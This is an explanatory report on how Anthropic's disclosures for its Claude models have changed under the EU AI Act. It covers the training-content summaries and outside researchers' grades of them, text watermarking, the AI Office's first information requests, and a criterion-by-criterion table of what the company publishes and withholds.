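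In 2023, Claude missed 28 points for information that the draft would have made public. Only eight of those points concerned training data, and the final Act no longer requires the training-data summary to single out copyrighted material. Computing power and energy use still appear in Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. But a provider has to show that documentation only to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, or to national authorities, and only on request. Bommasani and colleagues thought it "much less obvious" how disclosures that so few people see would lead to action.

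The final Act also places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", whereas the draft treated all providers equally. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. By default, a model is considered to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater, up from 2% or 10 million in the draft.

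The duties came in stages, as Malta's data protection authority explained in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025):

- From 2 August 2025, providers had to comply for new models.
- From 2 August 2026, the AI Office could enforce the rules for those models.
- From 2 August 2027, it can also enforce them for models that were on the market before August 2025.

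Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so it has until 2027 to make them comply with the Act. Claude Opus 4.1 narrowly missed that grace period. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4, Anthropic published the model's safety documentation on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a provider should meet each duty. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of the detail on transparency, copyright and safety. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

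Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, as CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. Anthropic wrote in its statement that the Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability". It welcomed the Code's mandatory safety frameworks, which it said built on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. It also asked for flexibility, because the industry was still working out how best to assess systemic risks. Anthropic didn't mention training data or copyright in the statement, though Claude had scored zero on both two years earlier.

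Anthropic has since declared itself a signatory. In April 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman who said the company had committed to the Code. Anthropic and the Commission were discussing the company's cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU. The spokesman said the obligation to assess and reduce risks covered services that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

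OpenAI, Google and Mistral all signed the Code and released new models after the duties began, but in December 2025 Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized them for publishing only brief descriptions of their training data.

### The training-content summaries

The Commission published a template for the training-content summary on 24 July 2025 and called it a "common minimal baseline". A provider marks which kinds of data it used, such as public datasets, licensed data, its own web crawls, user data and AI-generated data. It also gives the size of the text in one of three bands, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens" (words or parts of words). The bands reveal little about a large model. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in the same top band as SmolLM3, a small open model.

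Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard found summaries for 11 models from seven providers but none from Anthropic, not even for Claude Fable 5, its flagship at the time. He suggested that most of the missing companies were relying on the 2027 deadline. That deadline cannot explain why he found none for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Maynard may also have missed an existing summary, since he had no official register to check and other researchers had trouble finding Anthropic's too.

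Those researchers were at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), they reported that they had found Anthropic's summaries almost by accident, on a separate page. Under the template's guidance, a summary should appear in the context of the model, which AIAL took to mean alongside the model's other documentation.

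One of them is Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, the day the model went on sale in the EU. It contains the following:

- **Size:** more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.
- **Public datasets:** Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face.
- **Web crawling:** pages that Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected between March 2024 and July 2026.
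- **Private data:** material that Anthropic licensed from rightsholders or obtained from other companies, none of which it names.
- **User data:** chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it or sent feedback, and data from employees' use of internal models.
- **Other sources:** AI-generated data and "acquired physical texts".

When asked about Claude 4 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, Anthropic declined to name its main public datasets or give the size of its training data, according to Stanford CRFM. A year later, it published the name of one dataset and a rough size for Opus 5's training data. The legal duty probably contributed to this change, but the new answers are still too vague for the Index, which requires the five largest public sources and a size to one significant figure.

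AIAL mainly criticizes the summaries for leaving out what a copyright holder would need. Under the template, providers should list the domains they have crawled, and Open Future describes the expected list as the top 10% by volume of content. AIAL found no provider that had named specific websites. Anthropic lists categories, such as technical documentation and math sites, and domain endings, such as .com and .org, so a publisher can't tell from this whether ClaudeBot collected its pages. Anthropic also doesn't say in the summaries whether it took data from Reddit, which sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

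Anthropic states that it acquired "some data" up to July 2026, and AIAL objects that this wording leaves rightsholders unsure what happened to their material. Anthropic also does not say which version of Common Crawl it used. Each version covers a different period, so outsiders can't look up which pages that version contained.

AIAL credited Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for different models, whereas Google covers whole model families with a single document. Separate summaries can show how models differ in their data and in when they reached the EU market.

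AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's summary a C for transparency (56%) and a D+ for usefulness (49%). The summary did well on data processing but poorly on public and private data sources, where it got about 35% for transparency. These grades are one research group's judgements, and a D+ does not mean that Anthropic has broken the law.

AIAL's later overview, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, allows a comparison with other companies:

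| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Command A+ | Cohere | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

Aleph Alpha, the only company that scored below Anthropic in 2023, now has one of the best transparency grades on the list. Anthropic's grades are close to those of the other large American developers. Open Future argues that detailed summaries would not reveal real trade secrets, because the big developers all train on roughly the same public data. If so, Anthropic's argument about competition is weaker for web data, but not necessarily for licensed data or for how it mixes and filters its sources.

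AIAL also lists six Claude models that, in its preliminary view, should have a summary but don't: Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. All six came out after the duties began and before the earliest Claude models for which AIAL found a summary. The law may not require a separate summary for each, because a close derivative of an earlier model can share that model's summary. Anthropic might argue that Opus 4.1 is only an update of Opus 4, but that argument is harder to make for all six.

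### Marking Claude's output

Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it. Anthropic signed a second code of practice on this subject in July 2026, along with about 190 others. It now puts an invisible watermark in Claude's text and attaches a signed label to files such as images.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model normally uses a random number to choose each word from several candidates, some more likely than others. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it makes little difference whether the next word is "overcast" or "grey". The watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check later whether the words fit the pattern it produces.

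A single fit proves nothing, because ordinary text will sometimes fit by luck. Suppose, for simplicity, that each free choice would fit by luck half the time. A short passage would then have at least 13 fits in 20 choices about one time in eight. A longer passage would have at least 130 fits in 200 choices, the same proportion, less than once in 50,000 times. The watermark is therefore unreliable in very short passages. It is also weak in code and factual text, where often only one word is right and the key can't affect the choice.

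The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google tested it on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no significant difference in how users rated the answers. Anthropic also reports no effect on quality in its own tests. The watermark contains no information about the user. Light editing probably won't remove it, but a complete rewrite will. It can't be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

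The label on files follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The label is in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content, so a screenshot won't include it.

Anthropic says it applies the marks worldwide because it has no "durable way" to limit them to one region. On 14 August, it wrote that "future" models would carry the text watermark and that older ones would follow over the coming months. The law gives systems launched before August a transition period. Some early coverage made the change sound faster. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) reported on 11 August that Anthropic would watermark all of Claude's output from 2 August.

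Anthropic has now largely extended text watermarks to its older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with these watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, the watermark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

This kind of watermark would have earned Claude the point it missed for machine-generated content in 2023, but most people who read Claude's text cannot check for it. Anthropic offers a free checker for files, while only groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and certain businesses can use the text detector.

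### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

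It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic received a request. A request would not in itself mean that the AI Office suspected a company of breaking the rules. AIAL also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether providers' training-content summaries comply with the Act.

These requests can cover information that Anthropic has not published. If the AI Office asks how much computing power it took to train a Claude model, Anthropic has to answer, but the public may never see the figure.

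### The 12 criteria of 2023 today

Anthropic has expanded its public documentation most on tests and risks. The Claude 4 system card is more than 120 pages long. It reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, and to 98.76% with additional safeguards. Anthropic's newer *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

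Anthropic's disclosures about computing power and energy have changed least. For Claude 4, the company declined to give the Index the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, or the energy, carbon and water involved. The system card mentions a yearly analysis of the company-wide carbon footprint but gives no figures. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still lists the size and architecture of Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed.

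The table shows the position on each criterion. Where the evidence concerns Claude 4, Anthropic may have disclosed more for later models.

| Criterion | Points in 2023 (of 4) | What Anthropic publishes | What it withholds or leaves unclear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 0 | Types of source, Common Crawl by name, its crawler, broad size bands | Websites crawled, names of data suppliers, share of each source | Anthropic, Opus 5 training-content summary |
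| Data governance | 0 | General description of filtering and of removing illegal content | How each filtering method works and what it is for | Anthropic, Opus 5 summary; Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
| Copyrighted data | 0 | That it has licensing deals and follows websites' opt-outs "where appropriate" | Which works it used and who licensed them | Anthropic, Opus 5 summary |
| Compute | 0 | That Google and Amazon supply it with computing power | Model size, operations, chips, training time | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4; *Claude Debuts Another Opus* on model size |
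| Energy | 0 | That it has its carbon footprint analyzed every year | Energy, carbon and water figures | Anthropic, Claude 4 system card; Stanford CRFM |
| Capabilities and limitations | 1 | Descriptions of what each model does well, with benchmark results | Which abilities it specifically trained for after the initial stage | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
| Risks and mitigations | 1 | Risks, the measures against them, and results with and without most of those measures | Such results for some risks, including chemical weapons | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
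| Evaluations | 0 | Results for abilities, bias, misuse and other risks | Overlap between training data and tests; much of the code needed to repeat the tests | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
| Testing | 0 | Internal results and the names of outside testers, including US and UK government institutes | The terms on which outsiders tested the model | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
| Machine-generated content | 3 | Text watermarks and labels on files, with an account of their limits | Public access to the text detector | Anthropic, help page on marking |
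| Member states | 2 | The date each model reached the EU market | The summary has no breakdown by country | Anthropic, Opus 5 summary |
| Downstream documentation | 0 | Developer guides, and at least six months' notice before it retires a model | What it gives business customers privately under the Act | Stanford CRFM on Claude 4 |
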